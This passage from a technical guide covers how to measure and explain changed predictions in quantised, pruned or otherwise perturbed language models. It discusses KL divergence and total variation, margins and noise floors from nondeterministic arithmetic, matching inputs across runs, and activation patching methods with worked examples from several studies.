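Felicio measured this in 802 copies of 19 language models, perturbed by methods including quantisation, pruning, layer removal and random noise in the weights. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio compared their next-token probabilities at each position. An early change in prediction therefore could not alter the text that followed.

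The share of tokens whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of that share to the average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. At the median ratio, an average total variation of 0.04 means that the top choice changed for about 4.2% of tokens.

This near-equality is an empirical regularity with no mathematical guarantee. Felicio proves only that a choice can change if the total variation at that position is at least half the lead in probability, which would allow far more changes than compression produces. The ratio is near one because two effects roughly cancel. Larger margins are rarer, which raises the number of changes per unit of total variation, but probability also moves among tokens that have no chance of being chosen, which lowers it.

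Doubling a disturbance moves the margins about twice as far but increases KL divergence about fourfold, because KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. The number of changed decisions therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence.

The constant in this relation varied fourfold between combinations of model and text, mainly because reported KL divergences are averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose the divergence is 0.04 nats at every token of one text, while in another it is 0.16 nats at a quarter of the tokens and zero elsewhere. Both texts average 0.04 nats, but the average square root is 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the second should have about half as many changes.

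Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips ranked compressed models in nearly the same order on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Felicio's results agree for comparisons within one model and one text. There, KL divergence ranked 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order, counting only pairs of copies whose rates of change differed by at least 10%. Across models and texts, the error rate rose to 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

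### Where the relations break down

The square-root relation holds up to about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, the number of changes is about a fifth higher than the relation predicts. With 2-bit weights, 94–100% of token choices change, so the rate can hardly rise further as the divergence grows. Even there, total variation stays within about 25% of its usual relation. Total variation also did well on a collection of computer code, where the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models, though it was only 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, which was not in the original study.

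*Sirius-Tiamat* found a much larger failure. On familiar questions, its ratio was 0.92 for rounded weights but 0.07 for deleted layers. Deleting layers flattened the model's probabilities without reordering most of the answers. If an answer falls from 90% to 60% and the only other answer rises from 10% to 40%, total variation is 0.3 but the model still chooses the first answer. Felicio's language models with layers removed had only about 5% fewer changes than their KL divergence predicted, so the failure may depend on the type of model or on how many layers are missing.

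Another complication is that 16-bit arithmetic can represent only certain values. In Felicio's models, possible scores were 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart, so the top two tokens had exactly the same score at a median of 1.16% of positions. Even the slightest disturbance can break a tie, and ties caused most of the changes under the smallest disturbances. Felicio therefore recomputed the final scores with 32 bits before analysing margins.

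Felicio counts changed tokens, but a changed token may not affect whether the final answer is correct. Two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens, yet one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### How diffuse noise can look like a local fault

If every weight moves slightly, the answers with the smallest margins are the most likely to flip. The questions that the model newly gets wrong may still share a topic. If its margins are smaller on geography than on history, for example, uniform noise will break more geography answers without doing special damage to any component that handles geography.

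*QuantiBias* (2026) reports that as precision fell, models continued to refuse harmful requests but showed more bias in open-ended writing. It argues that safety training gives refusals wide margins, so noise that affects both behaviours equally changes only the open-ended writing, where margins are narrow. On this explanation, the pattern does not show that quantisation spared the components behind refusal and damaged those that restrain bias.

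A researcher can test such an explanation by adding random noise to all the weights, scaled to move the margins by the same average amount as the update. Felicio found that random noise changed about as many decisions as compression did at the same KL divergence. Similar counts don't show that the same examples changed, so the researcher should repeat the noise with several random seeds and compare which examples flip. If the noise flips the same examples about as often, the flips are no reason to suspect a particular component.

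Losses can outnumber gains even when wrong decisions are more likely to flip than right ones. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score two replies to a prompt and prefer the one with the higher score. Among one quantised model's decisions with small margins, 16.1% of the originally right ones flipped, as did 30.7% of the originally wrong ones. If 80 of 100 such decisions were originally right, these rates would give about 13 losses and 6 gains.

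Some disturbances shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. They defined the margin as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and found that the margin with the passage was approximately a linear function of the margin without it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one test, the new margin was 0.55 times the old one, minus 1.05 nats.

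A "yes" with a margin of 1.5 nats therefore became a "no" at about −0.2, while a "no" at −1.5 moved to about −1.9. On this line, every "yes" with a margin below about 1.9 nats flips, and every "no" stays a "no". The factor of one half in the approximation no longer applies, because the shifts are not equally likely to go either way. Wang and colleagues still found that flips were most common at small margins. Both random noise and a systematic push can therefore concentrate flips near zero, and only the direction of the shifts can distinguish the two.

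A model can also change substantially when few examples flip. When *Sirius-Tiamat* deleted the top six layers of its model, only 0.9% of decisions on familiar questions changed, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Multiplying the scores by a single fitted factor reduced the gap to 3.6%, so most of the increase came from a change in the scale of the scores.

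For this reason, researchers report flips alongside a continuous score, such as the margin, which can show partial effects like the one on question B in the table above. But the average margin can also change a lot because of confident examples whose answers were never in doubt, so it does not replace the count of flips. The choice of score also matters for activation patching.

### Separating near ties from confident flips

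Shewale and colleagues compare each margin with the typical size of the disturbance. They subtract the old margin from the new one for every example and take the standard deviation of these shifts, σ. They then divide the absolute value of each old margin by σ to get *z*. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability of a flip depends only on *z*:

| *z* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
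|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share that flips | 50% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |

In tests of 30 combinations of reward model and quantisation method, between 89% and 100% of the flips in each combination had *z* below 2. One quantised model lost 60 correct decisions and gained 59 on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, and about 98% of its flips in a larger set of comparisons had *z* below 2. Flips like these are mostly ordinary noise, which leaves little for a component to explain.

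Some chat models that acted as judges flipped decisions with *z* between 3 and 5, where the normal distribution predicts almost no flips. For one quantised judge, the normal distribution predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

Flips like these are better starting points for a search inside the model, but they don't prove that a component failed. A standard deviation doesn't measure the average shift, so a constant shift towards "no" could flip confident answers while σ stayed small. The disturbance may also be much larger for some kinds of input than for others. A single σ would then be too small for the more disturbed inputs and make their flips look more surprising than they are. A researcher can check for both problems by looking at the average shift and at the spread within each group of similar questions.

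The normal distribution is also less useful than the margin itself. It predicted too many flips in all 30 reward-model settings, and dividing by σ does not change the order of examples within one comparison. Ranking by margin alone placed a flipped example below an unflipped one about 93% of the time on the benchmark, and the fuller model did no better. Dividing by σ mainly helps researchers compare models whose scores have different scales, or decide which flips are too confident to attribute to noise.

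## Making two runs comparable

Since most flips come from near ties, an unintended difference between two runs can flip an example just as retraining can. The new version may have run on a different type of graphics card, or the evaluation software may have put the questions in a different template. A researcher has to rule out such causes before looking for a component that explains the flips.

### Three ways to match inputs

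The strictest match gives both model versions exactly the same input. The other two loosen this in steps:

| Match | Same in both runs | Can still differ | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical input, two model versions | Every token of the prompt | All the changed weights, and the software and hardware behind each run | The effect of the whole update on each example |
| Edited twin, one model | The model and most of the input | Anything else the edit altered, such as length or tone | The effect of that edit on each example |
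| Different inputs of similar difficulty, length or margin | The model and the matched properties | Topic, wording and every property left unmatched | An average difference between two groups of examples |

Inputs that are supposed to be identical still need checking. In his survey, Singh matched prompts by a hash of the full text and dropped any comparison in which fewer than 99% of the shared questions had matching prompts. In some leaderboard pairs, the original and compressed models had answered different sets of questions, which was not visible in the published averages.

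An edited twin can keep the correct answer, as the reworded French questions did, or change it in a known way. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, built twins that change the answer to test models that read images. In one harmful example, a picture of banknotes coming out of a small machine has the caption "look like a million bucks". Together they hint at counterfeiting, although neither is harmful alone. For each harmful example, a language model proposed a harmless caption, people checked it, and the researchers placed it on the same picture, which changed the correct label from "harmful" to "benign".

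When the correct answer differs between twins, a model that calls both harmful is right on one and wrong on the other. A model that changes its decision is either right on both or wrong on both. Saha and colleagues therefore report the share of pairs with a changed decision, which they call the flip rate, and the share with both answers right. On 457 pairs, the flip rate stayed below 50% for almost every combination of model and prompt, and the share with both answers right never rose above about 35%.

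The edit may also change more than the researcher wants. The harmless captions in this test are deliberately positive, so a model could tell the twins apart by tone. A third version of each picture, with a cheerful caption that still makes it harmful, would show whether the model is responding to tone or to harmfulness.

Sometimes no suitable edit exists. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how a model picks diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries, which are long and mention many conditions. Saha Roy paired each summary with another patient's, at a point where the model was making the same kind of decision, such as choosing the first letter of a code, but wrote a different token. Copying the outputs of eight attention heads from one run to the other restored 67% as much of the preference for the first patient's letter as copying all 1,600 heads did. Copying eight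 random heads restored almost none of it. This control matters because the two summaries differ in nearly everything, and any large disturbance might have moved the preference.

Matching on the margin answers another kind of question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the 60 lost examples from the earlier worked example depend on some head more than the 690 stable ones do. The lost examples will mostly have small margins, so almost any intervention would change more answers among them. The researcher can pair each lost example with a stable one whose margin in the old version was within, say, 0.1 nats. That removes the difference in margin, but the groups may still differ in topic or length. (Choosing examples because they flipped creates further problems, which a later section covers.)

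### Keeping token positions aligned

Activation patching usually copies a component's output from one position in the text to the same position in another run. An edit that adds or removes a token shifts everything after it. If each word below is one token, replacing "nurse" with "flight attendant" has this effect:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | nurse | said | that | |
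| Edited | The | flight | attendant | said | that |

Copying position 3 from the original would put the model's state for "said" where the edited run has "attendant". Any change in the answer might then come from the misplacement.

The simplest remedy is to choose replacements with the same number of tokens, such as "man" for "nurse". Otherwise, the researcher can match positions by word, copying the output for "said" from position 3 to position 4. One token of "flight attendant" then has no match. The words after it are also one position later, which can alter their internal states even if their meaning is the same. To measure that effect, the researcher can insert a neutral word into the original and see how much the answer changes. The last token before the answer always has a match, so patching only there avoids the problem but misses what happens earlier.

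When two versions of a model share a tokeniser, their tokens line up on identical prompts but stop lining up once their replies differ. Felicio avoided this by running both versions on the same fixed text.

Models with different tokenisers do not share token positions. To compare where a large model and a smaller student direct their attention, Saha Roy divided the text into stretches that could be matched across the two models: a line of the code list, a 32-word window of the patient's notes, or a sentence of the reasoning. Saha Roy then summed each model's attention within each stretch. This works because shares of attention can be added together, but it would not let a researcher move activations between models whose vectors have different lengths.

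### Template, decoding and scoring

A model's score also depends on the text around the question and on the rule that extracts an answer from the reply. Singh applied two extraction rules to the same Qwen2.5-1.5B replies to 1,000 GSM8K questions and got accuracies of 0.232 and 0.566. The stricter rule required a number immediately after four hash signs, but the model often put a dollar sign before the number, as in "#### $18". That rule rejected 617 replies, though another extractor found the correct answer in more than 330 of them.

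Singh then tested several settings on 200 of the questions. With the reference settings, the model got 57.5% right.

| Change to the evaluation | Accuracy | Lost | Gained | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples placed in separate chat turns | 51.5% | 30 | 18 | 24.0% |
| Strict extraction rule | 12.0% | 91 | 0 | 45.5% |
| Chat template removed | 47.5% | 42 | 22 | 32.0% |
| Software defaults (no chat template, five worked examples) | 49.5% | 38 | 22 | 30.0% |

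Compressing the same model to 4 bits caused an average churn of 28.7% on these questions, so three of the four settings caused more churn than compression did. Changing a setting can also raise accuracy instead of lowering it. On 400 MMLU questions, removing the chat template made 33 correct answers wrong and 51 wrong answers correct, which raised accuracy by 4.5 points. This was a small exploratory study of one model, and larger models may be less sensitive.

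One of these changes happened automatically. When Singh turned on the chat template, the evaluation software also moved the worked examples into separate turns. Researchers should therefore save the exact prompt as well as the settings that produced it.

The problem remains even if both versions share an extraction rule. If an update teaches a model to write dollar signs, the strict rule will record many losses even though the arithmetic is as good as before. Scoring both runs with a second rule and reading a sample of the flips will usually reveal these false losses. Templates cause a similar problem when one model has had chat training and the other has not, as in the later example of misleading hints.

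Decoding, the procedure for choosing each token, must match too. At a temperature above zero, the model samples its tokens, so two runs can differ by chance. Greedy decoding avoids sampling by always taking the most probable token, but it doesn't guarantee identical output.

### Why greedy runs can differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

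A graphics card splits long sums into pieces and works on them in parallel. The split can depend on the type of card, the number of cards and how many requests are processed at once (the batch size). Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding on every combination of two types of card, two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In one run, a model reached a point where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. At the same point in another run of that model, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the replies diverged from there.

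The effect on accuracy was largest for models that write out long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the following standard deviations in accuracy across the 12 settings:

| Number format | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 (also 16 bits, with finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 points |

AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so a variation of 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. MATH500 has 500, and the variation was about five problems. The noise in scores therefore looks very different depending on how many problems the test has. Replies also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per AIME problem in BF16. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for greedy runs and provide a method that saves memory by still storing the weights in 16 bits.

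Researchers who query a model through a company's API control very little of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver and library versions to the list of causes and notes that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. It also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which repeated runs at temperature zero differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

Two runs can differ numerically even when they produce the same tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token log-probabilities across repeated runs, which can reveal these differences. This is useful for studying components because it shows how much an internal measurement varies when nothing has changed.

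### Measuring the noise floor

A researcher measures the noise floor by comparing a model with itself. Both runs use the same weights and questions, and differ only in something that should not matter. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) did this for Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models that choose between named options, in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They counted decision changes on 2,400 questions. The table gives some of their results. An engine is the program that runs the model, and a kernel is the low-level routine for one of its operations.

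| Difference between the two runs | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| *Same weights* | | |
| Restart, llama.cpp engine, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Change of engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size of 1 or 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Change of kernel | 10 | 14 |
| *Compressed weights against 16-bit* | | |
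| 8-bit, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 4-bit, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

The effect of 4-bit compression is far above every source of noise. The effect of 8-bit compression is less clear, because it produced 21 changes in Clef-flash, hardly more than the 20 that followed a restart of the 4-bit version. But the 8-bit version ran in llama.cpp, where a restart changed nothing, so the noise floor for a comparison made entirely in that engine is zero. Someone comparing two published results without knowing how they were produced would have to allow for 20 changes from noise.

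The kernel is easy to overlook because the transformers library chose one of three implementations based on which packages were installed, and the version in this study did not report which one it used. Two researchers with the same model and code could therefore run different arithmetic.

One repeat may also give a poor estimate of the floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third copy of the 4-bit Clef server and found between 4 and 22 changed decisions, depending on which two copies they compared. Heavier use may add more noise than they saw in any of their tests. They cite Li and colleagues, who found that going from one to 64 simultaneous users changed up to 3.2% of answers in vLLM.

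*Sirius-Tiamat* found a much lower floor for its smaller model. Rerunning the uncompressed model with batch sizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and with the questions in reverse order, changed none of the 2,294 decisions and moved no probability by more than about 0.0001. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of change is 0 to 0.17%, and the upper limit corresponds to about four decisions.

The paper concludes that any compression method that changed at least one decision is above the floor. This is reasonable for the questions tested. Switching to FP16 changed two decisions that had stayed the same in every rerun, so the switch was responsible. But two changes, compared with none in the reruns, are too few to show that FP16 would change more decisions than reruns would on new questions. The reruns also used 32-bit arithmetic on a single card with one set of software, and the paper calls the result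 a lower bound on what a change of software would add.

A noise floor doesn't identify which flips are noise. If restarts change 20 decisions and an update changes 139, the researcher can't subtract and conclude that the update caused 119, because the same near tie might change under either one. A safer approach is to run each version several times and keep the examples that the old version always gets right and the new version always gets wrong. This discards the most unstable examples, so any conclusion applies to the more confident flips.

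### Keeping only the questions that both models get right

Researchers sometimes compare two models only on questions that both answer correctly. This restriction makes no sense for studying the examples an update flipped, because it removes all of them.

Restricting the comparison to questions that both models get right is useful when the researcher wants to know how the models respond to a further change, such as a misleading hint. If one model gets 90% of the questions right without the hint and the other gets 60%, the first has more correct answers that the hint could turn wrong. With the restriction, both models start with the same number of correct answers.

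It also removes some lucky guesses. Suppose two models know the same 600 answers on a test of 1,000 four-option questions and guess the other 400 independently. Each guesses about 100 of those correctly, for about 700 correct answers in total. If rewording the questions leaves the models' knowledge intact but makes them guess again, each loses about 75 lucky answers and gains about 75 others, so its accuracy stays about the same.

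A researcher who looks only at the 700 questions that one model originally got right will see 75 losses (10.7%) and none of the gains. Of the 625 or so questions that both models got right, only 25 were lucky guesses by both, and each model loses about 19 of those, or 3% of the 625. Looking only at questions both models got right therefore reduces the false impression of harm but doesn't remove it, and more of it remains if the models tend to make the same guesses.

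The questions that remain are also easier and have wider margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives a rough idea of how much this matters, although it sorts the questions by whether one model was right. Averaged over nine ways of compressing the fine-tuned model, compression changed 1.73% of decisions on questions the original model got right and 11.46% on those it got wrong. The original was right on 87.3% of the questions, so dropping those it got wrong would remove about 13% of the questions and about half of the changed decisions. We can infer little about the harder questions from a low rate of change after such a restriction, and a component found on the easy questions may not be the one that matters on the harder ones.

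### From one pair of checkpoints to a training method

Once the inputs and software match, comparing two checkpoints can show how they differ. Showing that the training method caused the difference requires more evidence, because training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Another run of the same method would produce a different model, as with the two copies of ResNet-152 described earlier.

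More test questions do not solve this. Suppose a method's effect on accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher repeats the training with *S* different random seeds. The standard error of the average effect is roughly

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + SE_{\text{questions}}^2}$$

where the last term is the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If σ is 1 point and the questions contribute 0.3 points, one training run gives a standard error of 1.04 points. Ten times as many questions reduce it only to 1.00. Five training runs with the original questions reduce it to 0.54.

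*Sirius-Tiamat* repeated its fine-tuning with two further seeds and compressed all three models in the same ways. Rounding weights to 4 bits in small groups changed 11.0%, 12.6% and 11.6% of decisions, each measured against the model's own uncompressed version. Deleting six layers changed 3.7%, 3.6% and 3.5%. These results support a claim about this way of fine-tuning this model, though three runs are few. They don't extend to other architectures. In a similar model built on a different encoder, deleting six layers changed 21.4% of decisions. (Quantisation methods that depend on a random sample of text need repeated samples too, as the later section on compressed models explains.)

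Training settings need to match as well. Saha Roy trained small models to imitate a larger one's written reasoning, then measured how much of a choice between similar diagnosis codes the small models' most important heads could restore. For SmolLM3-3B, the score was 0.476 when training kept the weights in 16 bits and 0.532 when it kept them in 32. Adding a loss that also taught the small model where to look raised the score to 0.771, a much larger change than the one from precision. For Qwen3-4B, the same addition gained only 0.027 at matched precision. If the precision had differed between runs, a gain that small could easily have come from the number format.

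Claims about a particular component are harder to replicate. Copies fine-tuned from the same base model usually keep their attention heads in corresponding places, so a researcher can test the same head in each. In models trained from different random starting weights, a head's counterpart may be in another position or layer, so the researcher has to repeat the search in each model.

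## Patching activations between matched runs of one model

Once a researcher has matched two inputs and measured the noise floor, the search inside the model can begin. The simplest case keeps one model and compares two versions of an input, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. Activation patching copies part of the computation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. (Copying between two versions of a model adds complications that a later section covers.)

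*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied an error that suits this method. Liu gave Pythia-1B, a small open language model with 16 layers, eight labelled examples such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a new description to label. The model labelled 56% of the dog descriptions correctly when the examples had a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" labels. It labelled none of the dog descriptions correctly when all eight examples were labelled "cat".

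### The procedure

For a dog description that the model gets right with mixed labels and wrong with "cat" labels, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on the mixed-label prompt and save the output of every component at every token position. This run is the donor.
2. Run the model on the twin prompt, where every label is "cat", and record its answer and the scores for "dog" and "cat". This run is the recipient.
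3. Run the twin prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component and position, overwrite the output with the donor's value, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Record the new answer and the new scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other components and positions, then repeat everything for other pairs of prompts.

With 60 failing examples and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, step 3 takes 8,640 runs even if each patch covers all positions at once. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moving on to blocks and heads only where those patches have an effect.

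Researchers can catch many programming errors by running patches whose results they already know. Copying a component's output from the recipient run back into that run should change nothing. If the prompts have the same length, copying the donor run's entire running state at every position into the recipient run should make all later layers repeat the donor run, so the model should give the donor's answer.

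The recovery rate of a component *c* is the share of failing examples that its patch corrects:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{wrong answers that become right after patching } c}{\text{wrong answers tested}}$$

A continuous measure can show partial effects. Let *m* be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so that *m* is positive when the right answer leads. The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

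$$e_c = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{good}} - m_{\text{failing}}}$$

The two measures can disagree, as in these invented examples:

| Example | *m*, good run | *m*, failing run | *m*, patched run | Normalised effect | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 50% | Still wrong |
| Y | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 25% | Right |
| Z | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 200% | Right |

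The patch closes half the gap on X without correcting it, while closing a quarter of the gap on Y is enough to correct it. The two runs were nearly tied on Z, so a small shift there is a very large percentage of the gap. The three percentages average 92%, mostly because of Z. Dividing the total shift (3.2 nats) by the total gap (6.4 nats) gives 50%, which describes the patch better.

### Restoring an answer and breaking one

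The procedure also works in reverse, with the failing run as the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda call the original direction "denoising" and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether a component's good value is enough to restore the right answer, while noising tests whether that value is needed to keep it.

Suppose that components A and B work side by side, and that both carry faulty values in the failing run. Either fault alone might be enough to spoil the answer, or the answer might go wrong only when both faults are present. Patching then gives these results:

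| | Good value of A or B alone into the failing run | Good values of both into the failing run | Faulty value of A or B alone into the good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault spoils the answer | Still wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Only both faults together spoil it | Right | Right | Still right |

If either fault alone causes the failure, restoring one component at a time finds neither A nor B, while breaking one at a time finds both. If the failure needs both faults, as in the two-component flip described earlier, restoring one at a time finds both and breaking one at a time finds neither.

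A real set of failures may contain a mixture. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, either fault alone would spoil 40, another 30 need both faults, and the other 30 depend only on A. Restoring A corrects 60 of them, restoring B corrects 30, and restoring both corrects all 100. The separate recovery rates add up to 90% because the sum counts 30 answers twice and leaves out the 40 that need both repairs. The shortfall from 100% therefore doesn't imply another cause. Putting the faulty value of A into the good runs breaks 70 of the good answers and putting in that of B breaks 40, for a total of 110%.

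Components in different layers add a further complication, because a late component may only pass on what earlier ones have computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Copying that neuron's output from a good run is enough to restore "Prize", because the output already includes the head's effect. Copying only the head's output does nothing if "Peace" is missing from the failing prompt. A researcher who only restored components would therefore find the neuron and miss the head. The researcher can trace the route between them with path patching, which changes only the input that one component receives from another.

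### Repairs in practice

In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 7, 10 and 11 from the mixed-label run into the run where every label was "cat". The average probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% in the mixed-label run. Liu estimates that this recovered 98% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. The estimate measures recovered probability, not how many flipped answers were corrected. Even full recovery would leave many answers wrong, because the model also made many mistakes with mixed labels.

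The choice of layers mattered. Liu tested all 560 possible sets of three layers. The average set recovered 18%, and the set of layers 7, 10 and 11 came second. That set also recovered between 95% and 104% in three groups of prompts that were not used in this comparison. However, those prompts contained the same eight examples in new orders, so they don't show that the result would hold for other examples.

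Single heads had much smaller effects. The best one recovered 16.7%, so the top four's separate effects add up to at most 67%, but patching all four together recovered 87.6%. Patching eight heads recovered 130%, so "dog" became more probable than in the donor run. The contrast was sharper in Llama-3.2-1B, where no single layer recovered more than 6.7% but the best five together recovered 89%. Someone who patched one layer at a time could have concluded that none mattered much.

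Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar gap when they patched groups of neighbouring MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL. The largest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the largest sum of separate effects. They suggest that the blocks may together do something none can do alone, or that patching a whole group stops faulty information from re-entering between the patched layers. A large joint effect is therefore an effect of the whole group and doesn't identify its middle layer as the source.

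Liu also tried replacing some heads' outputs with zeros. This left the probability of "dog" near zero and made the model worse on mixed-label prompts. There is no contradiction with the successful patches, since a zero removes misleading information without supplying the right answer, and other heads may still carry the error. But Liu's results section describes zeroing heads chosen by another method, and only one of the two it names is among the four patched heads. The discussion section says that Liu zeroed the four patched heads. The comparison is less secure if the two experiments used different heads. (The next section takes up removal and redundancy.)

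Patching in both directions gives stronger evidence when the results agree. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11. The model answered correctly when the prompt ended in "Answer:" but chose 9.11 when the prompt used a "Q: … A:" format. Copying the attention output of layer 10 from the correct run into the failing run corrected the answer, and copying it the other way produced the error. The same patch at layer 9 or 11 did not work.

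Sandoval repeated the repair 1,000 times, and it succeeded every time. All the repeats used one question at temperature zero, so they show that the repair is stable but provide little evidence about other numbers. Only two of five number pairs produced the error in the failing format. The patch corrected 9.8 against 9.11 but not 10.9 against 10.11. The paper also describes the setup inconsistently, because an appendix lists the "Q: … A:" format as the one that works. The results are good evidence about one example, but they don't establish how the model compares decimals in general.

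When Sandoval tried to copy the full state of a layer, the model produced gibberish such as repeated slashes and colons. Sandoval concludes that the model represents the two formats in incompatible ways. Misaligned tokens could also explain the gibberish, because the prompts differed in length and the patches covered only the positions that both prompts had. If the prompts had been aligned, copying the full state at every position would have reproduced the good run's next token whatever the format.

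### A search that found no single layer

Marín (2026) reports a negative result in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with a right and a wrong answer one token long. The model processed each question twice, once followed by each answer. Marín then copied the running state at one layer from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong answer and measured the right answer's score.

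In LLaMA-2 13B, the average effect of patching a single layer was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on questions that required a specialist rule, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and no group of layers stood out. Marín concludes that single-layer patching does not locate the difference between the runs, but leaves open whether the mechanism is spread over many layers or the method missed a local one. These conclusions come from the July 2026 revision of a paper first posted in March.

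Either conclusion is hard to draw, because the experiment as described should have given full recovery at every layer. The two inputs differ only in the last token, and in these models the state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the states at all earlier positions already match. Copying the whole state at the last position then gives every later layer the same input as in the run with the right answer, so the final scores should match too.

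Marín saw roughly full recovery at every layer in a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, but excluded the results, attributing them to a software fault. The figures do look faulty, since recovery averaged 138% on some questions. But in this design a patch at the input to the first layer can restore the answer, because it amounts to replacing the wrong word with the right one. Marín gave the opposite claim as one reason for the exclusion. The averages near zero in LLaMA-2 may therefore come from the patching code or from patching the wrong position.

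Full recovery at every layer would not have located the mechanism either, because when the runs differ at only one position, the whole state there contains all of the difference between them. To divide that difference among parts of the model, a researcher has to patch the outputs of attention blocks, MLP blocks or heads separately, as Liu did. Marín also supplied the wrong answers, so the experiment concerns how models process a given error, not why they make one.

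### Choosing what to measure

A recovery rate counts only answers that change from wrong to right. If four heads each supply a quarter of the shift required to correct an answer, patching any one of them alone gives a recovery rate of zero. If three of them have already shifted the answer almost to a tie, patching the fourth corrects it, and that head seems responsible for the whole shift.

Sandoval reports that patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10, which has 32 heads in total, repaired the answer, while patching seven never did. Sandoval takes this sharp threshold as a sign that the model switches between distinct modes of computation. But the threshold could also arise if each head moved the scores by a similar small amount and it took eight heads to change the answer. Measuring the margin after patching one, two and three heads would distinguish a gradual rise from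 a sudden switch.

Probabilities are continuous, but they exaggerate effects near a tie and shrink them elsewhere. If a component adds 2 nats to the score of one answer and the other scores stay fixed, that answer's probability rises from 50% to 88%, or from 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on where it started. The difference in log-probability between that answer and any other grows by 2 nats in both cases, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most.

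Measuring probability can also miss components that make an answer worse. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found two heads that work against the right name. In the failing run, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which in this direction meant a drop of about 2.7 points. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points and went undetected. The log-probability difference can fall below zero, and it detected both heads.

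The difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer becomes less likely, even if the right answer becomes no more likely. A patch that damages the model and makes all its answers about equally likely could move the difference for example X above from −3.0 to −0.1, which counts as a 58% recovery although the model no longer favours any answer. Checking the log-probability of each answer separately reveals this problem.

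For flipped examples, it makes sense to search with the continuous measure and then confirm the findings with the recovery rate. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise prefer continuous measures for exploring and accept accuracy for confirming. As a control, the researcher should also patch examples that the model got right in both runs and count how many the patch breaks (collateral changes).

### Activations outside the normal range

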